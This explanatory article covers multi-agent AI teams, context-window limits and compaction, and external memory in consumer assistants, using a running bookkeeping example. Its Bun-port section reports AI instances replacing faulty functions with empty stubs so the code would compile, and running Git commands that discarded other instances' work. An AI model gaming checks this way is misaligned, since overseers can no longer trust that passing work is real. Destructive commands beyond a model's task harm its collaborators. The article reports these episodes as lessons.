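Debate between equals did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%), but the average effect of using a team across all six benchmarks was −0.3%. The software and terminal tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so their smaller differences are weak evidence.

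The records of individual runs help to explain the extremes. In one finance task, separate subagents could examine regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, because none needed the others' results to begin. The lead then combined the findings. A single agent explored the same sources in sequence and didn't examine any of them in enough depth. In *PlanCraft*, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave one subagent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third did anything necessary, and the team's messages used up tokens it needed for reasoning.

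Larger teams also need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team therefore has little left for its own part of the work. The estimated practical limit is three or four agents, though in a separate test one of the weaker models did best with seven.

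They also found that teams tend to lose when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this holds, teams should become less useful on any given task as models improve, though better models may also take on harder tasks where a team could help. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on a statistical interaction that the researchers report only as a "directional pattern" after accounting for having just six benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored below the threshold, yet centralised teams did much worse. The main tests also stop at GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

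This work reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the records, and are easy to misread as failure rates. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The study is described as a comparison at equal compute, but the paper isn't entirely clear on this. It states that all designs had the same budget of reasoning tokens, but elsewhere puts the teams' use at 1.6 to 6.2 times that of the single agent. If the teams did use more, their losses on *PlanCraft* count more heavily against them and their gains in finance are less impressive. Xu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents the same tools and retrieved material as teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the single agents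 often matched or beat the teams at much lower cost. Dividing a job is therefore worth considering when its parts can proceed separately or when the material won't fit in one context window, but it is usually a mistake when each step depends on the one before.

### Cognition's revised position

Yan later narrowed his objection. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), he reports that Cognition now uses teams in which one agent does all the writing and the others advise. For example, a reviewing agent checks Devin's code before a person looks at it. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

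The reviewer works best when it starts without any of the writer's context, which seems to contradict his earlier advice to share everything. He explains that models make worse decisions as their context gets longer, and that a reviewer with no account of the writer's intentions has to reason from the code itself. The two pieces of advice are compatible because they apply to different jobs. Agents whose work must fit together need access to one another's decisions, but a critic may do better without the writer's reasons. The writer then uses the user's instructions to decide which criticisms to act on, so a single agent still makes the decisions.

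Cognition had less success when it let a cheap model consult a stronger one. The cheap model, SWE-1.5, was poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Pairs of strong models did better. For larger jobs, a manager Devin divides the work among child Devins, but managers tended to give overly detailed instructions and act as though the children shared their context. The children didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to others until Cognition's engineers worked on the problem. Yan still considers networks of freely negotiating agents mostly a distraction. These are a company's reports about its own product, and they don't include a comparison with a single agent at equal cost.

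He acknowledged some impressive demonstrations in which large numbers of agents had built a web browser or a compiler, but he thought those projects had a simple test of success that most real software lacks. Less than two weeks later, another project of this kind began.

### Sixty-four instances and one program

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner supervised the conversion alone over 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 workflows in Claude Code. Each workflow was a loop that gave tasks to instances of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 instances ran at once, and the whole job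 would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

Most of the choices that could have conflicted were settled in writing before the translation started. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, which became a porting guide. A workflow then determined how long each part of every data structure had to stay in memory and wrote the answers to a second file. Other instances checked the two documents for contradictions, and Sumner read both himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For the accounts, the equivalent of these documents would be a note specifying which exchange rate both subagents should use.

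For each file, one instance wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the new code would have freed the same memory twice, even though it compiled without errors.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Instances that shared a working folder ran version-control (Git) commands that set aside or discarded changes across the whole folder, so they disrupted one another despite having the same goal and the same guide. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 instances on each. Later, instances told to make the code compile began replacing faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped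 within hours.

Bun's tests made it possible to judge the result as a whole. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions of the program, and they make over a million individual checks on each of the three main operating systems. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once everything passed on all six platforms.

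The finished port had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Another came from a temporary number that one instance had put in, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. No later instance did so, and no part of the process ensured that one would. The temporary number lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

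The estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison found an unreleased version of Bun inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the tool already ran on the port. Anthropic also reports that its developers migrated ten code packages in one month, so Bun was not an isolated success. But migrations suit teams of agents unusually well, because most design decisions were already made in the old program and the work can be divided by file. No one ran the same job with a single agent for comparison.

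### What makes a team act as one agent

A shared goal is necessary but not enough. The instances that discarded one another's changes all had the same goal, and so did the two subagents that produced the £40 error. They also needed a shared record of decisions that each could read before acting. Yan recommends common to-do lists and plan files for this reason, and the porting guide served this purpose for Bun. A record of only finished results comes too late, because by then the work already contains the conflicting choices.

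No guide can cover every choice, so a team also needs one decision-maker. In Anthropic's research system this is the lead agent, and in Cognition's it is the writing agent. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. Agents failed to use information established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, compared with 8.3% in teams whose lead checked the work. In the Bun port, however, Sumner made many of the decisions himself, watching the output and rewriting the workflows when they went wrong. The 64 instances acted as one partly because a person was in charge, which makes the port weaker evidence that an AI system can unify itself.

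In the accounts example, the lead could write in a shared file that each invoice is recorded at the exchange rate on its date and that any exchange difference is recorded with the payment. A single instance could then post all the entries. The £40 would appear as an exchange loss, and the lead could use the file to explain it to the bookkeeper.

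## Memory within a session: the context window and compaction

A team of instances can coordinate through a shared file, but each instance can act only on the parts of the file that the harness has copied into its context window. Hardware limits how much text the window can hold, and models use long texts less reliably than short ones. When the window fills up, some of the text has to be removed.

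### How a model uses earlier text

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of each token so far, and turns the results into weights:

*a*ⱼ = *e*^(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ *e*^(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*)

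output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of each key and *v*ⱼ is the value of token *j*. The weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. When the January assistant reaches the invoice for 4,000, a query can match the key at "euros" and bring the currency into the calculation. But if the match is weak, the remark has almost no effect, even though it is still in the window.

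A layer has several attention heads, each of which does this separately. The key-value cache holds the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token, and about 33 GB for 100,000 tokens. This is the cache for one conversation. A server that handles many conversations at once needs a cache for each, although conversations that begin with identical text can share that part.

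Longer contexts also take longer to process. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) reports that running time rose markedly and non-linearly as the input grew from nothing to 15,000 words, for models including Llama-3.1-70B.

Windows have nevertheless become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a documentation page for developers, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. At the dimensions above, a full window would need a cache of about 344 GB, though the real model may be built quite differently. OpenAI charges double the normal input rate for prompts over 272,000 tokens, and a tenth of the normal rate for cached input. A month of a small firm's invoices would probably fit in such a window, but the model might not use them all equally well.

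### What happens as the text gets longer

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The tasks included finding scattered items, answering questions from documents, learning from examples and understanding code. For each ability they drew a curve of score against length and took its average height:

average = Σᵢ Δᵢ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

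where *s*ᵢ is the score at one test length and Δᵢ is the distance to the next. The test lengths double each time, so about half the weight in the 1-million-token average falls on the stretch above 512,000. They then combined the averages for different abilities with scores on some tasks of fixed length.

Raising the range's upper limit from 128,000 to 1 million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode lost 60.5%. The score is cumulative, so the drop at 1 million tokens itself could be larger.

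The losses also varied widely by task. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88.21 to 47.31 on retrieval and from 74.87 to 30.51 on question answering, but it still scored 97.96 on learning from examples. Many models' code scores fell less. For the accounts, the retrieval loss is the most worrying, because the euro fact is one sentence among hundreds of invoices.

Part of the measured fall occurred because the test software cut out the middle of any text longer than a model's window. Models with short windows therefore lost some marks because they never received the relevant text, rather than because they overlooked it.

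Accuracy also falls well below 1 million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things that weren't in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of invented answers rose from 41.67% to 53.89%. One model lost no accuracy, so a decline over this range isn't inevitable.

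These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models don't improve on every measure. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra had regressed on long-context reasoning.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

Even a short conversation can go wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. If the simulated user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours and must then revise its answer to five.

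"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Spreading the instruction over several messages reduced performance by an average of 39%. In a control that listed the same pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the loss.

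To see what had changed, Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared the best runs with the worst:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but a given conversation was much more likely to go badly. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and rely on their own earlier attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the effect appeared even when the instruction was split into only two parts.

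Five of the six tasks didn't involve long texts, so the length of the context can't be the main explanation. Repeating the earlier facts helped only somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the whole instruction at once and 59.1 when the instruction was split across messages. Restating everything so far in each new message raised the score to 65.3. Restating everything only at the end raised it to 76.6, but a real user doesn't usually know which message will be the last.

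The users were simulated, and the models are now old. The cause is also disputed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose capability, and they report a method that significantly reduces the drop. Their argument is partly consistent with Laban and Hayashi's finding that most of the loss was in reliability.

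Coding conversations can have both problems: they run long, and some information arrives late. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet started well but declined sharply in later turns. On a sample of 12 conversations, it did better with a smaller window, even one of 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well but still had the separate problem of forgetting.

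It is therefore safest for the bookkeeper to mention the euros in her first message. If she mentions them after the assistant has posted the invoice at £4,000, the assistant has to connect the remark to an earlier entry and correct it, which the tested models were weak at doing.

### A drift that came from the filler

A long session might also weaken the character that an agent's instructions give it. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, tested for this in Ada, a research assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Ada's character comes from a 4,200-token document, the Card, which describes its values and voice and gives sample answers. Tanner filled the context with neutral bureaucratic text, asked each of a set of fixed questions 50 times, and compared the first ten tokens of the replies.

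The comparison measured the distance between the sets of replies to two questions, which is 0 if the replies have the same mix of openings and about 0.833 if they have no openings in common. With a short context, all three pairs of test questions had the maximum distance. At about 143,000 tokens, two of the distances had fallen to 0.793 and 0.804. In a related test, Ada had always opened its reply to a challenge about its identity with "I", but at 155,000 tokens it opened with "This", as the same model did without the Card. The character seemed to be fading as the context grew.

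But the filler was a single repeated block of text. When Tanner used varied text of the same total length, the distances didn't change up to 150,000 tokens. Tanner therefore attributed the fall to the repetition and withdrew the claim that length had caused it. The change from "I" to "This" has not been tested with varied text, and neither have the effects beyond 150,000 tokens.

The corrected result is only weak evidence that Ada's character lasted. Without the Card, the model also scored the maximum distance at every length, so an agent that had completely lost its character could have produced the same numbers. The experiment also tested only one agent, and Tanner rated the quality of its answers. It is more useful as a warning that filling a window with looped text, an easy way to lengthen a test, can create the effect the test is meant to detect.

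### Compaction, step by step

If a session outgrows the window, the simplest remedy is to delete the oldest messages. This is called rolling truncation, and it would remove the bookkeeper's remark early, because it came at the start. Compaction replaces the old text with a summary instead. A typical version has four steps:

1. **Trigger.** The harness counts the tokens and starts compaction when they pass a set limit, before the window is completely full.
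2. **Summary.** A model, usually the one doing the work, receives the conversation and writes a shorter account of the task, the decisions so far and what remains to be done.
3. **What stays.** The harness builds a new context from its standing instructions, the summary and perhaps the latest messages. It drops the rest, although it may save a transcript elsewhere.
4. **Restart.** The model processes the new context and carries on. The old cache belongs to the old text, so the software must compute new keys and values for everything after the first change.

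Suppose the assistant has posted the invoice for 4,000 euros correctly, and compaction begins halfway through January's accounts. The assistant hasn't yet reached a second invoice from the same supplier, for 2,500. If the summary records that this supplier bills in euros, the assistant can convert the sum at 0.86 and post £2,150. If it records only that the first 140 invoices are posted and balanced, the assistant will probably post £2,500. The second summary is accurate but omits the currency, and the model has to choose what to keep before it sees which details the remaining invoices will require.

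Losses compound when a long job needs several compactions. If each one keeps a particular detail nine times in ten, and the chances are independent, the detail survives ten compactions with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Keeping it 99 times in 100 would raise this to about 0.90. In practice, the chances are probably not independent, since a fact that one summary states prominently is easy to copy into the next. But a later summary can't restore a fact that an earlier one left out unless the user repeats it or the assistant finds it in a saved record. A harness can avoid this risk for a few crucial facts by copying them unchanged into every new context.

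Compaction also isn't a dependable way to remove unwanted habits. As Tanner notes, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models in long coding sessions and found that compaction did not reliably reset a persona that had drifted, while a single reminder did restore it. In Tanner's own preliminary test, however, putting the Card back once after ten turns of pressure to be agreeable brought no recovery in Ada's replies.

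### One model, two harnesses

The clearest evidence that carried state matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra's results differed widely between harnesses. Scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score, as do unsolved levels.

The argument over harnesses began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

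OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI noticed shorter deliberation and better learning when it kept the reasoning, and a further gain from compaction, but it did not report a separate score for each change.

In September, ARC Prize ran Astra on non-public games in two setups. Astra had only its own notes in the Standard harness, and had retained reasoning and compaction in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, it wrote notes on rules, positions and unfinished plans in a compressed code of its own.

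| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points when both harnesses use max effort and 45.1 when both use high. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens in total on games that both harnesses solved at the same setting. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning spends much of its effort reconstructing that reasoning.

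The bottom row complicates that explanation. If "none" means the model did no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so the 61.5-point gain must have come from something else in the adapter, perhaps a fuller record of the game. The comparison shows that the information passed between steps can matter more than how long the model thinks at each step.

But carried state alone wasn't enough. Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. Astra must have been much better at using what it kept, or at playing the games.

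People disagree about which score to credit to Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW objects that this score came from an assembled system, whereas the product on sale is a model. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score in the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness is 62.7%, still far higher than Sol's.

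ARC Prize had a good reason to begin with a minimal harness, since a specially built one can give misleading results. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported in March. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to any customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The adapter's features are general, so the objection to specially built harnesses doesn't apply to them, but Chollet acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

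ARC Prize now treats the harnesses as measuring different things and reports their results separately. That seems right, because neither figure measures the model alone. The lower figure is better for comparing models under the same conditions, and the higher one is better for predicting how Astra will perform with OpenAI's context management switched on. A firm choosing an assistant for its accounts would care more about the higher figure, but it would also want to know what information the assistant was carrying forward. A bookkeeper could check a visible note for the word "euros", but not the hidden reasoning, which even ARC Prize couldn't see.

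## Memory kept outside the model between sessions

A note that the bookkeeper can read can also be kept after the session ends. By February, the context window that held the remark about euros is gone, but the harness can supply the remark again from an external memory. This is a store outside the model, such as a text file, a database or a list of short facts about the user.

In *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 297 memory designs for agents that handle images, sound or video as well as text. They distinguish the context from memory, the mechanism that determines what survives and when it can return to the context. A stored entry therefore has no bearing on the accounts until something retrieves it.

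### From a remark to a ledger entry

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, add a memory to the loop that makes a model an agent. If *M* is the store and *h*ₜ is the record of the current session at step *t*, then

*m*ₜ = Retrieve(*M*, *h*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

*M* ← Update(*M*, *h*), once the session is over

The model now chooses its action *a*ₜ from both the session's record and the retrieved text *m*ₜ. Retrieving and updating each involve several decisions, and the euro fact can be lost at any of them.

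Someone or something must first write the fact down. The bookkeeper can ask the assistant to remember it, the model can save it unprompted, or a background process can extract it from the transcript later. A useful entry names both the supplier and the currency. "Converted the January invoice at 0.86" records what the assistant did but not why, and "a supplier bills in euros" doesn't identify which of a firm's forty suppliers it means.

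The software then stores the entry with the information needed to find it later. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested restaurant assistants whose database has one record per session. Each record contains the user's ID, the start and end times, a summary, the extracted facts and a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the session in searches.

Entries also need upkeep. In March the supplier switches to US dollars, and the bookkeeper mentions it. If the software adds a second entry, the two will contradict each other. If it overwrites the first, the assistant will get March right but may give the wrong currency when she asks about January's invoice. It is safer to keep both facts with their dates, recording euros until the end of February and dollars from 1 March. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that a memory should track when each entry is valid and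 where it came from.

What the assistant retrieves depends on when it searches and what it searches for. At the start of the March session it has only the request to close the accounts, which has little to do with one supplier's currency. A second search, once the invoice is in the window, could use the supplier's name and would probably do better. But each search takes time and money. To save cost, He and colleagues retrieved memory only once per subtask in their experiments.

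Finally, the model has to use what it retrieved, and it can overlook a sentence from a memory store as easily as any other sentence in a long context. If the March invoice is for 4,000 and the dollar is worth 0.75 pounds, an assistant that retrieves and applies the updated entry posts £3,000. An assistant that relies on the January entry posts £3,440, which looks just as plausible in the ledger.

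### Profiles, files and similarity search

The simplest form of external memory is a profile, a short text that the harness inserts into every session. The assistant doesn't have to search for it, so it can't fail to find it. But a profile takes up space in every context window, so it has to be short and leave most things out. It might record that the user keeps the books for a small firm and likes brief statements, but omit the currency of one supplier.

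In another design, the model keeps its own files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a version for developers, who store the files on their own systems. The model can create, read, update and delete files in one directory, which it checks before starting a task. The January assistant could create a file of supplier notes, and the March assistant could edit the relevant line. The bookkeeper could read the same file. The files can hold far more than a profile, but the model has to keep them in order and open the right one.

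A large store needs a search. An embedding model is a network that turns a piece of text into a vector, and training arranges the vectors so that texts about similar things point in similar directions. The software computes a vector for each entry when it stores it, and another for each query. It then ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between the query *q* and the entry *m*:

cos(*q*, *m*) = *q*·*m* / (|*q*| |*m*|) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *q*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *m*ᵢ²)

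The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the query "which currency does this supplier use?" has the vector (3, 4) and the January entry has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An entry about the layout of the owner's statement, with the vector (4, −3), scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the search does not return it.

Now suppose the software stored the March correction as a separate entry with the vector (5, 12). The correction scores (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) ≈ 0.97, almost the same as the entry it should replace, because both are about the supplier's currency. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in subject, but not which is true or more recent, so a small difference in wording could put the old entry first.

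Developers therefore combine similarity with other conditions. In Merin and colleagues' system, a language model writes a database query that ranks sessions by similarity, can restrict them to certain dates, and typically returns the top three. Another option is keyword search, often with a method called BM25, which scores an entry by the words it shares with the query. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, so it suits searches for a supplier's name. Searching a store and inserting the results into the model's context is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

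### Why small failures multiply

A fact changes the accounts only if every step works:

*P*(applied) = *P*(written) × *P*(retrieved, if written) × *P*(used, if retrieved)

If the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9 (invented figures), the assistant would apply the fact about 69% of the time, the product of the three, even though no step fails more than 15% of the time. If an entry depends on two independent facts, such as the currency and the firm's rule about which day's exchange rate to use, the chance that the assistant applies both is the square of that product, or about 47%.

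A perfect search would raise the probability for one fact to only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A profile also makes retrieval certain, but it probably lowers the chance that the fact is saved, because a short text has less room for minor facts.

The assistant also writes the fact once but has to retrieve and use it every month. If the supplier had kept billing in euros and each month's attempt were independent, the chance of getting every month from February to December right would be 0.9 × (0.85 × 0.9)¹¹, or about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same store and a similar query will often produce the same result. An assistant that gets February right will probably get April right too, and one that misses the entry may keep missing it.

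### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

Consumer assistants combine these forms. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of "saved memories" that the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes what has since replaced this list for many users, a background process that merges the contents of many past conversations into one current account of the user. An early version supplemented the saved list from April 2025. The 2026 version can work without the list and also revises entries over time, for example by changing a trip planned for July to one the user took in July.

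According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It doesn't keep every detail or search the history for every reply. An older help page, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, advised users to explicitly save anything they always want ChatGPT to consider. That is sensible advice for a detail such as a supplier's currency, which may come up in one conversation a month and could easily be left out of a summary of all the conversations because it seems minor.

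Anthropic has moved from consolidating memory periodically towards writing it immediately. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, combines past chats into a summary every 24 hours and supplies it to each new conversation outside a project. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a set of short files, one per topic, which Claude updates during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a deadline that moves to September, which Claude takes into account in the next conversation. If the bookkeeper mentions the euros in the morning, Claude can already have that fact in a second conversation that afternoon.

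Claude Cowork, a product for handing over longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that Claude Code does not use them. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, so it can still find a fact that was never saved as a memory entry if someone asks about it.

Writing a fact to memory immediately makes it available sooner, but a background process can compare what the user said in several conversations before it writes an entry. Neither company has published a comparison, so it is hard to tell which approach loses more information.

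Google's Gemini gathers memories in two ways. Users can enter facts by hand or ask Gemini to remember something during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini can also learn from past chats without being asked, and Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that this setting would be on by default. A broader feature, Personal Intelligence, adds material from connected services such as Google Photos and YouTube. In June 2026 the memories also became available in spoken conversations, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026). For companies, Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* lists sample memories, including a rule that all new proposals for a certain project go to a named reviewer.

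### What the products keep apart, and what users can change

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have ways to stop one piece of work from affecting another. In ChatGPT, a user can give a project its own memory. Chats in the project can then refer to one another but not to anything outside it, and outside chats can't refer to them. OpenAI recommends this for managing clients. Claude gives every project a separate memory and limits searches of old conversations in the same way. In Gemini, users can switch off personalisation for one chat, although Google notes that the model can still use the earlier part of that chat. All three also offer temporary or "incognito" chats that don't add to memory. ChatGPT can still use existing memories in a temporary chat if the user chooses that at the start.

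These barriers can also block facts that the user needs. A freelance bookkeeper with several clients would want one project per firm, so that one firm's suppliers don't appear in another's accounts. But if she mentions the euros in an ordinary chat and closes the accounts inside a project with its own memory, the assistant won't have that fact in February.

Users can inspect and correct much of what the products store. ChatGPT shows an editable memory summary and sometimes lists the sources behind a reply. OpenAI warns that neither is complete, so ChatGPT may still use a wrong currency that doesn't appear in the bookkeeper's summary. Claude lists its files by topic, and a correction to one file applies to every later conversation. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owner can switch memory on or off for everyone. The owner can't view or edit an individual's entries in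 the product, but administrators can export them. The firm's owner could find out which currency the bookkeeper's assistant had stored by asking the bookkeeper or checking an export.

Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists facts that Claude won't save even on request, including financial account numbers, government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. The assistant could remember that a supplier bills in euros, but it would have to look up the supplier's account number in the accounting software each month. Claude also leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns them on.

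### Recalling a fact and acting on it

The usual way to test a memory is to ask questions about it. *LongMemEval* (2024) did this for chat assistants with 500 questions about facts scattered through earlier conversations. It covered five abilities:

- finding a stated fact;
- combining facts from several sessions;
- reasoning about dates;
- using the latest version of a fact that had changed;
- declining to answer when the history didn't contain the answer.

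Both commercial assistants and models with long context windows did much worse than they should have. Dividing the history into smaller units, adding extracted facts to the search index, and accounting for dates all helped.

Later systems do much better. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts the published results at 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. It also points out that the test's design is limited because every correct answer is something a speaker actually said. A system could correctly answer a test question about the March change of currency and still post the invoice in euros.

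OpenAI's evaluations come closer to measuring use. One tests whether ChatGPT answers correctly when the reply requires a fact about the user. Another tests whether it follows the user's preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own product. The two tests also use different questions, so the gap between their scores isn't an exact measure of how often ChatGPT recalls something but fails to act on it.

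*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the question format from what users said to what an agent has experienced. Its 451 questions cover how particular websites behave, including their workflows and recurring pitfalls. The memory system receives records of earlier work and must return a short body of evidence for answering each question. A new bookkeeper picks up this kind of knowledge in the first few months, such as the fact that one supplier's invoices don't show the currency. However, the test still ends with answering a question rather than completing a task.

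### When later tasks depend on earlier ones

He et al. designed *MemoryArena* to close this gap. It has 701 tasks, each divided into an average of about seven subtasks that the agent carries out in separate sessions. The agent can't do the later subtasks properly without information from the earlier ones.

In the shopping tasks, for example, the agent buys six products in order, choosing each from five options. Two of the five are incompatible with its earlier purchases, and a further rule, such as the highest rating, determines which of the other three to buy. In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is fixed and five to eight others join one at a time. A new traveller might ask to have dinner with Rebecca, another traveller, on the second day, or to stay in a hotel rated at least two levels above hers. The remaining tasks involve web searches that add one condition at a time, and chains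 of results from research papers in mathematics and physics.

The researchers gave the same model, GPT-5-mini, different kinds of memory. The baseline put the full history of earlier sessions into the context window. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
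| Keyword search (BM25) | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| GraphRAG, which links entries in a graph | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| Mem0, which condenses the history into entries | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Letta, which has separate working and archival stores | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 |

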